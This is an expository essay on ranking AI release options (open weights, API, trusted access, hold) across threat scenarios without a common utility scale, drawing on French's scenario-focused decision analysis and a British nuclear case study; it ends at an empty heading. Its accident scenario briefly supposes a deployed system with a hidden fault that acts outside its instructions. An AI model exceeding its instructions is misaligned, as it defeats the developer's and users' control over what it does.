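# Ranking deployment options across threat scenarios without a common utility scale

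## Deployment options, threat scenarios and utility scales

Scenario-focused decision analysis (SFDA) is a method for comparing courses of action when the people involved cannot agree on how likely different futures are or how much each would matter. Analysts describe several scenarios, each a set of outside circumstances, carry out a separate decision analysis for each, and present the results side by side. The method comes from business strategy and energy planning. It also suits developers of artificial intelligence (AI) who are deciding how widely to release a new system that criminals may try to misuse and that may cause accidental harm.

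An analysis of deployment options across threat scenarios produces a table with one column of scores for each scenario. The scores in each column rank the options for that scenario. Most ways of reaching an overall ranking depend on whether scores can also be compared across scenarios.

### An imaginary release decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a system and has four options. It could release *open weights*, irreversibly publishing the system's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter it. It could offer a *general API* (an application programming interface, through which customers' software sends requests), keeping the system on its own servers and selling access to anyone who signs up. It could offer *trusted access*, giving a less restricted version to a short list of vetted organisations. Or it could *hold*, with no outside release for now, while its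 own staff keep using the system.

The developer evaluates these options in three threat scenarios. In *cyber misuse*, criminal groups want AI help breaking into computer networks. In *biological misuse*, a few people with some laboratory training want help making a dangerous pathogen. In *accident*, nobody intends harm, but the system has a fault that testing missed, and it eventually acts outside its instructions.

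A utility is a number that represents how good the developer considers a consequence to be. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, weighted by probability. In each column below, 0 is the worst consequence that the scenario's analysts considered and 100 is the best. The numbers are fictitious.

| Option | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Accident |
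|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| General API | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| Trusted access | 70 | 80 | 45 |
| Hold | 30 | 65 | 90 |

Under cyber misuse the order is general API, trusted access, open weights, hold. One can imagine why: defenders gain from wide access, the developer can cut off a customer who attacks people, and holding the system back leaves the defenders without it while the criminals use something else. Under biological misuse the order is trusted access, hold, general API, open weights, perhaps because few honest users need the dangerous knowledge and a single failure could be enormous. Under accident it is hold, general API, trusted access, open weights. (Trusted access falls below the general API here on the assumption that the vetted organisations put their less restricted version into systems where a fault costs more.)

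So each scenario has a different winner. General API beats hold by 60 points under cyber misuse and loses to it by 25 and 30 points in the other two scenarios. We can weigh the 60 against the 25 and the 30 only if a point is the same size in every scenario.

The general API option scores 90 under cyber misuse, and the hold option scores 90 under accident. Each score places the option between the worst and best consequences listed for that scenario. Nobody has compared the worst consequences on the two lists with each other, or the best, so the two 90s are not on a common scale.

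### What kind of number a utility is

Scales differ in which features of their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, only the order is. Finishing places in a marathon are ordinal, since the runner in second place may have finished one second or ten minutes behind the winner. On an interval scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a real zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10 kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

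Utility is an interval scale because of how people measure it. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the standard account, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. A gamble is a list of outcomes with a known chance for each, as in a casino. Someone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. Those preferences determine the spacing between the utility values. The decision analyst Simon French, who has done much of the theoretical work on SFDA, takes the same view of utility. *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (French, 2025) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's description of it as "a scale itself based upon probability".

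In the cyber column, the score of 60 for open weights means that the developer is indifferent between open weights and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best consequence on the cyber list and a 40% chance of the worst. The developer is also indifferent between open weights and a coin toss between general API (90) and hold (30), since the average of 90 and 30 is 60.

Now take any such scale $u$, multiply it by a positive number $a$, and add a constant $b$:

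$$u' = au + b, \qquad a > 0$$

This is a rescaling. If a gamble gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility on the new scale is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\bigl(a\,u(x_i) + b\bigr) = a\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) + b,$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every gamble's score goes through the same formula, and since $a$ is positive, whichever of two gambles scored higher before still scores higher. The two scales describe exactly the same preferences, and nothing the developer would choose inside that scenario could tell them apart.

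Squaring every entry in the cyber column, by contrast, keeps the four options in order but breaks the tie between open weights and a coin toss between general API and hold. Open weights becomes 3,600, while the coin toss becomes 4,500 (half of 8,100 plus half of 900). A column of utilities therefore contains more information than a ranking, but it does not give absolute amounts.

Scores can be rescaled for mundane reasons, without the developer changing its mind about anything. Suppose the accident analysts add to the bottom of their list a catastrophe that none of the four options could cause, and score it 0. The old worst consequence might then move up to 50. Each old score is halved and 50 is added, so the accident column, from top to bottom, changes from 20, 60, 45, 90 to 60, 80, 72.5, 95. Hold still comes first, and its lead over general API is still twice general API's lead over trusted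 access (30 and 15 before, 15 and 7.5 after). But hold under accident used to score the same as general API under cyber misuse and now scores five points more. Open weights used to score three times as high under cyber misuse as under accident and now has the same score in both.

Temperature scales have the same problem. A reading of 90 means nearly boiling water in Celsius and a hot afternoon in Fahrenheit. A known formula converts one temperature scale to the other, but so far we have no formula for converting between the columns of the table. Asking more questions about gambles inside a single scenario will not produce one, because the answers would be the same whatever $a$ and $b$ the analysts had picked for that column. A common scale, on which a point means the same gain in every scenario, needs an additional judgement that involves more than one scenario.

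### Scenarios, states and deep uncertainty

A state of the world has a stricter definition than a scenario, which matters if we read the three columns as states and average over them. The term comes from Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book founded the theory that most decision analysts use. As *Cynefin* (French, 2015) restates it, a state is a possible description of the world that leaves no uncertainty open, and the set of states covers every possibility, so the decision maker is sure that one of them is true. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Savage called a limited model made up of states, acts and consequences a small world.

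Savage wrote that planning one's whole life in a single such model would be "utterly ridiculous", and he thought even a picnic or a game of chess was too complicated for it. Binmore explains that Savage asked only that a person's judgements be consistent with one another, but that making them consistent requires thinking through, in advance, every piece of information that might turn up. This is feasible only in a small world.

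If the only things that mattered in the running example were whether criminals sought help with hacking, whether anyone sought help with a pathogen, and whether the system had a hidden fault, there would be eight states, one for each combination of yes and no. Exactly one state would be true, and the eight probabilities would add up to 1. The three scenarios, however, can overlap, since the system might have a hidden fault in the same year that criminals try to misuse it, and it is also possible that none of them occurs. Their probabilities therefore need not add up to 1, and an average that used them as weights would count some futures more than once and leave others out.

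French stresses that people who draw up a set of scenarios do not claim that it covers what will happen. Beliefs about Savage's states converge on the truth as evidence accumulates because the true state is in the set, but a set of scenarios may not include the truth. Some scenarios are included even though no participant believes in them. In French's example, the parties to a debate about the environment examine a world where all nations agree to drastic cuts in carbon emissions and every business and household sincerely tries to make them. Asking which policy would be best in that world can be informative, but it is hard because people must report the judgements they would make in a world they have never seen, and the analyst cannot check their answers against reality.

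Stewart, French and Rios (2013), in *Integrating Multicriteria Decision Analysis and Scenario Planning*, describe many other uses of the word "scenario". Some decision analysts use it for one path through a decision tree. Planners in the tradition of the oil company Shell use it for a coherent story about the outside world, which leaves out the strategies they test against it. Political advocates include the policies in the story. The South African scenarios of 1991–92, for example, had names like "ostrich" and "flight of the flamingos", and the flamingo scenario was plainly the only one people were meant to want. Stewart and colleagues insist that scenarios for decision analysis describe outside forces, separate from the options. The accident scenario above therefore begins with a hidden fault rather than an accident, because whether the fault hurts anyone, and how badly, depends on which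 option the developer takes.

Analysts use scenarios mainly when uncertainty is deep. In a 2003 study for the RAND Corporation, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions with consequences, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Some writers use the term more narrowly. French (2022), in *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds*, applies it to cases where experts and decision makers cannot agree on some of the probabilities. Ram (2012), in a thesis on strategic choice, considers both how to find probability distributions for threats and how to value consequences. The wider definition is more useful here because disagreement about value is one reason utility scales differ.

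Analysts usually deal with a doubtful probability by varying it to see whether the recommended option changes. French points out that this stops helping when the plausible values run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, since it may then show only that very different options could each be best. In SFDA, analysts instead fix the disputed matter at an interesting value in each scenario and analyse the rest as usual. French gives the example of an energy supply that relies heavily on nuclear and renewable power. Its prospects depend on whether and when anyone develops large-scale storage, such as an underground heat sink, a new kind of battery or a hydrogen economy, and experts disagree about all of this. Analysts can still build a scenario in which the battery arrives by a given year and do conventional calculations within it. In the cyber scenario, they similarly take it as settled that criminals are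 looking for help, but use a probability distribution for the number of break-ins that would follow from each option.

### Why the scales may not match

Analysts who work on each scenario separately tend to set its scale separately too. Security engineers score the cyber column, biologists score the next, and the people who test the system for faults score the last. Each team labels its own worst consequence 0 and its best 100. The cyber team's 0 might be a month of crippled hospital computers and the biologists' 0 an epidemic, but no one is assigned to compare the two.

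Some comparisons would be hard even for a single team, because the harms differ in kind. Within one scenario, the options risk much the same kind of harm and differ largely in the amount. Across scenarios, the developer has to compare stolen money and records with deaths from disease, and both with the loss of its customers' trust after an accident that was its own fault.

Where stakeholders differ in their fundamental values, Stewart and colleagues suggest building a scenario for each group's ideal future, so that everyone can see how a strategy would fare in their own ideal future and in those of others. Suppose the developer added one scenario based on the hopes of open-source programmers and another based on those of public-health officials. Points in the first column would measure gains by the programmers' values, and points in the second would measure gains by the officials' values.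 Matching the two scales requires comparing how much something matters to one person with how much something else matters to another. Economists call this interpersonal comparison of utility and have long disagreed about whether it makes sense.

The decision maker's own values may also change with events. Stewart and colleagues imagine a developing country whose government cares about both social equity and conservation. Its politicians might well trade one against the other differently in a boom, when they can persuade voters to accept costly conservation measures, than in a recession. Stewart and colleagues also cite earlier work by French and others on nuclear emergencies, in which the criteria themselves depend on what has happened. An AI developer that had lived through a biological attack might care much less about revenue than it does today. If the biological column reflects what the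 developer would want after such an attack and the cyber column reflects what it would want in calmer circumstances, it is almost as if two different decision makers had produced the two columns.

The table looks the same in all of these cases, but it could reflect either of two situations. In the first, the developer has a view, or would form one after some thought, about how the distance from 0 to 100 on the cyber list compares with the same distance on the biological list, but nobody has asked for it. A longer meeting could supply the missing $a$ and $b$. In the second, there is no such view to find. Even with all the facts in and every question asked, it might be neither true nor false that a certain step in one column is bigger than a certain step in the other. The first situation is like having two thermometers whose unit labels have worn off, while the second is like having a thermometer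 and a sound meter, whose readings can't be converted to a common unit.

Separate teams suggest the first situation. Differences in kind, differences between stakeholders and changes in values make the second more likely, but they do not establish it. For example, people who buy a cheaper car with fewer safety features trade money against a risk to life, and many of them could say roughly how much risk they would accept for a given saving. It is worth finding out which situation applies before asking for an exchange rate between columns, because people who have no such rate will usually produce a number anyway if pressed.

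### How scenario planning and decision analysis came together

For a long time, scenario planners did little calculation, while decision analysts worked within a single view of the future. Wright and Goodwin (1999) complained that decision analysis was unlikely to challenge a manager's existing view of the future. They recommended scenario planning as a standard first step and called the combination "future-focused thinking". *Enhancing Strategy Evaluation in Scenario Planning* (Goodwin and Wright, 2001) addressed planners' lack of a good way to evaluate strategies across scenarios, since informal evaluation might lead them to choose an inferior strategy.

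As Stewart and colleagues describe it, Goodwin and Wright's procedure starts with a list of criteria. The analyst builds one value function, a weighted sum of scores on those criteria, applies it to every option in every scenario, and shows the decision maker the resulting table. Engineers planning power systems were making similar tables in the late 1990s. Such a table has a common scale only because the procedure assumes that the same weights and value function apply in every scenario. The example of the government in a boom and in a recession is an objection to that assumption.

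*Combining scenario planning and multi-criteria decision analysis in practice* (Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei, 2007) built on this framework. The journal version, dated 2006, reports two cases in which the framework supported real strategic decisions. According to Stewart and colleagues, Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei had difficulty judging all the combinations of option and scenario on one basis. They therefore analysed each scenario separately, allowed the weights to differ, and looked for options that held up across scenarios without adding scores from different scenarios together. Each analysis fitted its scenario better, but the scenarios no longer shared a common scale. French cites one of the cases, an Italian one, as a sign that decision makers find scenario-focused work harder to interpret than conventional analysis.

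Stewart and colleagues instead proposed treating each pairing of a criterion with a scenario as a separate criterion with its own weight, which reintroduces comparisons between scenarios as explicit judgements. They accepted that in some applications it would be enough to show decision makers the separate analyses and let them decide.

French then asked what justified the numbers. To measure someone's beliefs and preferences, an analyst compares them with a reference experiment, a randomising device with known chances such as a probability wheel. Savage's axioms build such a device into the small world. Several small worlds would have several devices, and French warned in 2015 that many numerical comparisons between scenarios would then be meaningless. His remedy was a single device shared by all the scenarios, which became the basis of the axioms he published in 2022. In 2015 he wrote that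 this makes the calculations comparable across scenarios without implying that the scenarios are equally likely or equally important. That seems right for probabilities, since a 60% chance on a shared wheel is the same chance in every scenario, but it is too strong for utilities. A utility score of 60 is equivalent to a 60% chance of the best consequence in that scenario and a 40% chance of the worst, and sharing a wheel does not determine how the best and worst consequences of one scenario compare with those of another.

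## Ranking the options inside one scenario

French's 2022 axioms give each scenario its own decision theory, and the scenarios share only a measuring device. Each axiom is a condition on a person's judgements. For example, someone who ranks trusted access above hold, and hold above open weights, must also rank trusted access above open weights. Anyone who accepts all the axioms for a scenario has to rank its options by expected utility.

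### A small world for each scenario

French treats a scenario as a small world in Savage's sense. In the notation that French used in 2015, with a label $s$ added for the scenario, it has four parts:

$$M_s = \{\Theta_s,\; C_s,\; F_s,\; \succeq_s\}$$

The set $\Theta_s$ contains the states. Under cyber misuse, these might be low, moderate and high skill among the criminals. The set $C_s$ contains the consequences, which might be a failed attack, a contained outage and a widespread outage. The set $F_s$ contains the acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. Trusted access, for instance, might lead to a failed attack if the criminals' skill is low, a contained outage if it is moderate, and a widespread outage if it is high. We write $f \succeq_s g$ when the developer considers $f$ at least as good as $g$ in scenario $s$.

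Savage's small world had only the first three parts. French includes the preferences because he sees the model as describing both an ideally rational person and that person's surroundings. This suits scenarios, which may differ in what people want as well as in what happens to them.

The biological scenario has its own four parts. Its states might describe the attackers' laboratory, and its consequences would be the number of people who fall ill. "Trusted access" is the same business decision in both scenarios, but mathematically it is two different functions, one that maps criminal skill to outages and one that maps laboratories to illness. Each relation $\succeq_s$ compares only acts in its own scenario, so the notation cannot express the claim that "trusted access" under cyber misuse is better than "hold" under accident.

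The analyst decides how much detail to put into a small world. Savage looked for a general rule and could not find one, although he thought people mostly agree in practice. French cites Bordley and Hazen, who showed in 1992 that a model with too little detail can miss correlations and make reasonable preferences look irrational. Suppose the cyber analysts write "contained outage" without specifying whose computers go down. The developer might seem to value this consequence differently from one question to the next because it is picturing a hospital in one case and a furniture shop in the other. Splitting the consequence in two would remove the apparent inconsistency.

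### Why nested small worlds do not fit

Savage did consider more than one small world at a time, but his were nested. Each state in a smaller world is a group of more detailed states in a larger one. For example, "moderate skill" might divide into two states, depending on whether the victims have updated their software. The largest world is the grand world, which contains every event and every possible act in the person's future.

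French sees the same pattern in scientific computing. For a single system, scientists may have a full mathematical model that nobody can solve, an approximation that a computer could in principle solve, and an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the approximation. All three describe the same system, so observations of it are relevant to each.

Scenarios do not fit together in this way, because cyber misuse is neither a more detailed nor a less detailed version of accident. The developer could try to build a larger world containing both, with a state for every combination of criminals, pathogens and hidden faults, but would then need a probability for each combination. People turn to SFDA because they cannot agree on such probabilities. A single small world also has a single set of preferences, so it cannot include one scenario that uses the values of open-source programmers and another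 that uses those of public-health officials.

A more technical problem is that each scenario would have its own device for the reference experiment, whereas nested small worlds can share one. Savage's theory does not relate a tenth of the wheel in the cyber scenario to a tenth of the wheel in the accident scenario.

A theory can justify comparing a 10% chance in one scenario with a 10% chance in another only if it states that the wheel is the same in both. French concedes that worrying about this may be "mathematical pedantry", and an analyst would surely take the same wheel to every meeting. He considered adding an eighth axiom to Savage's seven to make all the devices equivalent, but preferred to define the reference experiment separately from any scenario and then measure the judgements in every scenario against it.

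### What the axioms require

French's axioms cover the reference experiment, beliefs and preferences. The requirements below follow the form textbooks generally use for this kind of theory.

The reference experiment needs a wheel with sectors of every size from nothing to the full circle. The person must judge any two sectors of equal size to be equally likely, wherever they are on the wheel. The chance of a sector is then its share of the circle. These assumptions don't involve hacking or pathogens, so the person needs to accept them only once.

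Inside each scenario, the person must be able to compare any two events, whether on the wheel or in the small world, and judge either that one is more likely or that they are equally likely. These comparisons must be transitive. Adding a third event to both, if it overlaps with neither, must leave the comparison unchanged. So if moderate skill is more likely than low skill, "moderate or high" has to be more likely than "low or high". The spin of the wheel must also be unrelated to the criminals. Finally, every event must have a sector of the wheel that is equally likely, and the size of that sector is the event's probability.

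The person must again be able to compare any two consequences or gambles in the scenario, and these preferences must be transitive. The person must prefer a larger chance of the best consequence when choosing between two gambles that can yield only the best or the worst. For each consequence in between, there must be a gamble of this kind that the person considers exactly as good. Replacing a consequence in a larger gamble with something the person considers exactly as good must leave the larger gamble equally good.

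Critics have mostly attacked this last condition, substitution. Maurice Allais constructed choices in which many people give up a much larger expected prize for certainty, in a way that no utility function can reproduce. French replies that such paradoxes may arise because the choices are described too simply. His defence has some merit, since a person who would feel foolish after turning down a sure prize and winning nothing faces a worse consequence than "no money". But if we can add to the description whenever someone violates substitution, it is hard to tell what would count as a violation.

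The requirement that a person can compare everything is also strong, but here it applies only within each scenario. The axioms require the developer to compare a contained outage with a widespread one, but not to compare an outage with an epidemic.

### Working out a score of 70

To calculate the score of 70 for trusted access under cyber misuse, an analyst needs three probabilities and three utilities. The analyst can obtain all six using a wheel with a green sector of adjustable size.

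The analyst first measures the developer's beliefs by offering it a choice between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if the criminals have low skill, and the other pays out if the wheel stops on green. The developer chooses the wheel when half of it is green, but bets on the criminals when only a quarter is. The analyst adjusts the green sector until the developer has no preference between the bets. This happens at 40%, which is therefore the developer's probability that the criminals have low skill. The same procedure gives 50% for moderate skill and 10% for high skill. The three probabilities add up to 100%, as they should. If they had added up to 115%, the analyst would have pointed this out and asked the developer to reconsider.

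For the utilities, the prizes change. The best consequence on the cyber list is a failed attack, so it scores 100, and the worst is a widespread outage, which scores 0. The analyst now asks the developer to choose between

- a contained outage for certain, and
- a spin of the wheel, with a failed attack if it stops on green and a widespread outage if it does not.

The developer prefers to spin the wheel when 90% of it is green, and prefers the contained outage when 30% is green. It is indifferent at 60%, so a contained outage has a utility of 60.

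The outage's score of 60 out of 100 is a probability, not a rating made by feel. It comes from the developer's statement of how much risk of a widespread outage it would accept to avoid a contained one.

We can now fill in two rows of the cyber small world. For the general API, suppose moderately skilled criminals also fail, because many more companies have used the system to repair their software.

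| Option | Low skill (0.4) | Moderate skill (0.5) | High skill (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | attack fails (100) | contained outage (60) | widespread outage (0) | 70 |
| General API | attack fails (100) | attack fails (100) | widespread outage (0) | 90 |

For trusted access the sum is

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 0 = 70.$$

Why should the developer care about this average? The substitution condition provides the answer. The developer thinks a contained outage is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a failed attack and a 40% chance of a widespread outage, so we may put that gamble in its place. Trusted access then has only two possible results. The attack fails with probability

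$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7,$$

and a widespread outage follows with the remaining probability of 0.3. In the same way, the general API gives a 0.9 chance of a failed attack and a 0.1 chance of a widespread outage. Both options are now gambles between the same best and worst consequences, and the developer has already agreed to prefer the one with the larger chance of the best. Expected utility is that chance, multiplied by 100.

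An analyst would then test the developer's answers. Suppose the list also contained a brief slowdown, which the developer had scored at 80. The developer should be indifferent between the slowdown and a coin toss between a failed attack (100) and a contained outage (60). If it clearly prefers one, at least one of the scores is wrong. The analyst would also vary the numbers. If the utility of a contained outage were anywhere from 50 to 70, trusted access would score between 65 and 75, still well below 90. Changing this utility affects the size of the gap, but no value up to 100 would put trusted access ahead, because in this table the general API does at least as well against criminals of every skill level.

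### What the theorem allows

The main theorem extends this reasoning to any number of scenarios. If a person's judgements satisfy the axioms, then for each scenario $s$ there is a probability distribution $P_s$ over its states and a utility function $u_s$ over its consequences such that, for any two acts $f$ and $g$,

$$f \succeq_s g \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sum_{\theta} P_s(\theta)\,u_s(f(\theta)) \;\ge\; \sum_{\theta} P_s(\theta)\,u_s(g(\theta)).$$

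The sums run over the states in $\Theta_s$, and integrals replace them if there are infinitely many states. The judgements determine $P_s$ completely but $u_s$ only up to rescaling.

This difference between $P_s$ and $u_s$ determines what we can compare across scenarios. Suppose the accident analysts, using the same wheel, find a 10% chance that a hidden fault spreads to another company's systems. The developer considers this as likely in the accident scenario as highly skilled criminals are in the cyber scenario, because both events match the same sector of the wheel. The comparison is meaningful even though the scenarios themselves may have very different probabilities, or none that anyone can agree on.

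The theorem remains true if we replace the utility $u_s$ in each scenario by $a_s u_s + b_s$, with a positive $a_s$ and any $b_s$ chosen separately for each scenario. The axioms do not connect these choices across scenarios, so the analysts can freely choose six numbers for the table with three scenarios. Using the same wheel in every scenario does not make the scores comparable, because the scores of 70 for trusted access under cyber misuse and 45 under accident are chances in gambles with different stakes.

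Rescaling a column doesn't change the ratios between its gaps, so we can compare those ratios across scenarios. Under cyber misuse, general API leads trusted access by 20 points, and trusted access leads open weights by 10. Under accident, hold leads general API by 30, and general API leads trusted access by 15. In both scenarios, the winner's lead over the runner-up is twice the runner-up's lead over third place. Under biological misuse, the winner's lead is smaller than the runner-up's, at 15 points against 25. These ratios reflect the developer's preferences, but we can't use them to determine whether 20 cyber points matter more than 30 accident points.

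### The future of British nuclear power

French, Rios and Stewart (2011), in *Decision Analysis and Scenario Thinking for Nuclear Sustainability*, tried scenario-focused analysis on the question of how much nuclear power Britain should have. They compared four policies:

- current plans
- no new nuclear, in which existing plants would run to the end of their lives while gas and renewable power filled the gap in the short term
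- less gas, with more nuclear and renewable power
- go it alone, with no further connections to the European grid.

They placed these policies in six scenarios. The Base Scenario stays as close as possible to the plans of the time. Three more are based on the anthropologist Mary Douglas's division of society into cultural groups, and each describes how the world might develop if one group's values prevailed. The Hierarchist scenario has strict regulation, fast planning and enough trust in regulators that an accident would probably not end nuclear power. The Entrepreneurial scenario has lighter regulation and fast planning, but investors are more likely to abandon nuclear power after an accident. In the Egalitarian scenario, regulation is strict and slow, and an accident would almost certainly end the programme. Douglas's fourth group, the fatalists, has no separate scenario because the Base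 Scenario is adequate for it. The last two scenarios change only whether Britain's economy declines or grows relative to the rest of the world.

Within each scenario, a decision tree covered four uncertainties:

- whether Britain would have a workable way of capturing carbon by 2020
- whether a substantial hydrogen economy would exist by then
- whether a planned link to the European grid would be finished on time
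- whether and in which decade a serious nuclear accident would happen.

For each path through the tree, a spreadsheet projected costs, carbon emissions, supply shortages and similar quantities from 2010 to 2060. A weighted sum turned these into a single loss, and averaging over the tree gave an expected loss. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

French and colleagues ran the model for two groups, industry and consumers, and supplied both groups' weights themselves. No consumer or company took part, and the research team doubted whether its own assumptions were as consistent as an expert's would have been. The study therefore tells us very little about nuclear power, but it does show how the method works. These are the consumers' expected losses:

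| Policy | Base | Hierarchist | Entrepreneurial | Egalitarian | Economic decline | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plans | 269.65 | 208.53 | 186.25 | 241.12 | 190.92 | 245.29 |
| No new nuclear | 255.72 | 202.73 | 195.14 | 231.29 | 178.91 | 239.68 |
| Less gas | 270.94 | 207.78 | 192.26 | 234.87 | 185.49 | 246.06 |
| Go it alone | 269.26 | 208.02 | 185.87 | 239.44 | 190.03 | 242.83 |

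The "no new nuclear" policy is best for consumers in five scenarios and worst in the Entrepreneurial one. The Hierarchist scenario also has fast planning, so fast planning alone cannot explain the reversal. "Go it alone" has a lower loss than current plans in every scenario, though often only slightly. In the Base Scenario, the losses of these two policies differ by 0.39, while those of the best and worst policies differ by 15.22.

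Reading along the rows can mislead. Under current plans, consumers have an expected loss of about 191 if the economy declines and 245 if it grows, but that doesn't mean they should hope for decline. In the table's caption, French and colleagues warn that comparing losses between scenarios, or between consumers and industry, is meaningless, and that the meaningful results are the rankings. This is stricter than the 2022 theorem, under which ratios of gaps within a column also have a meaning. The caution is reasonable here because nobody had derived the weights from choices between gambles, so there was little reason to trust the spacing between the losses.

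Ranking the policies by industry's losses gives the same order as the consumers' in every scenario except the Hierarchist one, where the two groups agree on the best policy but disagree about the other three. The 2011 table seems to misprint industry's ranks under economic growth. It lists them as 2, 1, 3 and 4, in the order of the policies above, but the losses beside them (2,308.88, 2,269.14, 2,326.31 and 2,278.66) imply 3, 1, 4 and 2, which matches the consumers' order. The printed ranks put going it alone last for industry, but by its losses that policy comes second.

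### Doubling one column

Suppose a consumer group wants a single, cautious recommendation. It finds each policy's largest loss in any scenario and picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest. With the numbers above, every policy's largest loss is in the Base Scenario, and the group picks the no new nuclear policy, which has a loss of 255.72.

Now double every loss in the Entrepreneurial column. This is a permitted rescaling, since it leaves every preference inside the scenario unchanged. Going it alone still comes first there and no new nuclear still comes last, and all the ratios between gaps are the same as before. But the largest losses have changed:

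| Policy | Largest loss before | Largest loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Current plans | 269.65 | 372.50 |
| No new nuclear | 255.72 | 390.28 |
| Less gas | 270.94 | 384.52 |
| Go it alone | 269.26 | 371.74 |

Doubling the Entrepreneurial losses moves no new nuclear from best to worst and puts going it alone first. The rule effectively used only the Base column before the change and only the Entrepreneurial column afterwards. A smaller increase of 39% is enough to put no new nuclear last, and so is adding 76 to each Entrepreneurial loss, which leaves the gaps between them the same. None of this changes the policies, the beliefs or the preferences within each scenario, so the group's "careful" choice depended on how the analysts happened to scale one column. Other popular rules for combining scenarios have similar problems.

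A fair objection to this demonstration is that the six columns already seem to share a common scale. They all came from the same spreadsheet, and each group appears to have used a single set of weights for all the scenarios, so a tonne of carbon or a pound of cost added the same amount to the loss in every scenario. Doubling one column would then make that scenario's losses look larger only because the numbers had been changed.

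The objection works only if the same amount of cost, carbon or shortage is equally bad in every scenario. That may be true, but a pound on the electricity bill may well hurt more when the economy is declining, and a blackout may matter more in a society that has replaced its petrol cars with electric ones. Someone who believes that the weights should stay the same would have a reason to reject the doubling, but that belief is an additional judgement about how the scenarios compare. It cannot be inferred from the use of one formula, just as using the same exam paper in two schools doesn't show that a mark is worth the same in both. French and colleagues were not making this judgement, since they warned against comparing the columns.

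### Judging from inside an imaginary world

French's doubts about asking for judgements in a world nobody has seen apply to values as well as facts. French points out that people who have often been in a situation know how its outcomes affect them and don't have to guess. If a security manager is indifferent between a contained outage and a gamble with a 60% chance of no outage and a 40% chance of a widespread one, the analyst can bring up the last contained outage and ask whether that still seems right.

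If he is right, the three columns of the developer's table are not equally trustworthy. Security engineers have experienced many outages, but hardly anyone has experienced a deliberate epidemic. Both teams can answer questions about a wheel and end up with numbers between 0 and 100. The consistency checks can show that the biologists' answers fit together, but not that the biologists would give the same answers after an attack.

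French and colleagues wanted every scenario to begin with a narrative, partly for this reason. They thought people had to understand what was driving events in a scenario before they could say what they would believe and want there. A good narrative probably helps, but it could also make one outcome more vivid than the rest and bias people's answers towards it.

The statistician Glenn Shafer described ordinary decision analysis as an argument by analogy. The analyst works out what a perfectly consistent person, with beliefs and preferences much like yours, would do in a simplified version of your problem, and you decide whether the resemblance is close enough to follow that person's example. In his latest paper, French adopts this view and adds that the judgements linking a model to the real world cannot be quantified. The analogy is looser inside a scenario, because the person is idealised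 and the scenario may also describe a world you don't believe in.

French is also unsure how useful decision makers will find the results. In 2015 he wrote that there was little agreement on how to display several scenarios and explore them with decision makers. The nuclear study had suggested that a table of results would help interested groups see where they agreed and disagreed within each scenario, but it left open whether such tables help people deliberate.

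The layout may be part of the difficulty. Readers are easily tempted to compare six columns of similar-looking numbers, and a warning in the caption is easy to miss. Printing only the ranks would remove the temptation, but it would also hide how close some of the policies are. In the Base Scenario, readers would see going it alone in second place and current plans in third, but not that the two were almost level.

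## Options that do worse in every scenario

Ranks alone would be enough to compare some options across scenarios. The general API ranks above open weights under cyber misuse, biological misuse and accident, so the developer does better with it whatever a point is worth in each scenario. Trusted access also scores higher than open weights in all three, by 70 to 60, 80 to 5 and 45 to 20.

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. General API and trusted access both dominate open weights. Hold does not, because it scores 30 under cyber misuse and open weights scores 60. General API, trusted access and hold each come first in one scenario, so none of them dominates another.

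Dominance depends only on how the options rank within each column, so rescaling a column or squaring its entries doesn't change it. In the British nuclear study, going it alone is an option that, for consumers, dominates current plans, even though values can't be compared across columns.

### Dominance and scenario weights

Suppose the developer wants one overall score for each option. It could give each scenario a weight, multiply each column by its weight, and add along the rows. Write $A_s$ for the utility of option $A$ in scenario $s$, and $w_s$ for that scenario's weight, which may be zero but not negative. Then $A$ is at least as good as $B$ in every scenario exactly when

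$$\sum_s w_s A_s \;\ge\; \sum_s w_s B_s \quad \text{for every set of weights } w_s \ge 0.$$

The proof uses the difference between the two sums, $\sum_s w_s (A_s - B_s)$. If $A$ is at least as good as $B$ in every scenario, none of the terms is negative, so the total can't be negative either. For the other direction, suppose $A$'s sum is at least as high under every set of weights. One of those sets gives cyber misuse a weight of 1 and every other scenario a weight of 0. The sums are then the two cyber misuse scores, so $A$ is at least as good under cyber misuse. The same argument works for each other scenario.

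So board members who disagree completely about how to weight the scenarios can still agree that open weights is worse than the general API. For any two of the other three options, some scenario weights favour one and some favour the other. The result also explains why dominance needs no common scale. A constant added to a column cancels when we subtract $B_s$ from $A_s$. Multiplying a column by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that number, and the condition already covers every possible weight.

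The board members do have to accept the scores within each column. A score usually combines several criteria, and someone who cared most about letting outside researchers inspect the system might rank open weights first in all three scenarios. A stricter test would follow the proposal by Stewart and colleagues to treat each pairing of a criterion with a scenario as a separate criterion. The general API would then have to match open weights on revenue, security and researcher access in every scenario, and it would probably fail on researcher access.

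### What rough comparisons can settle

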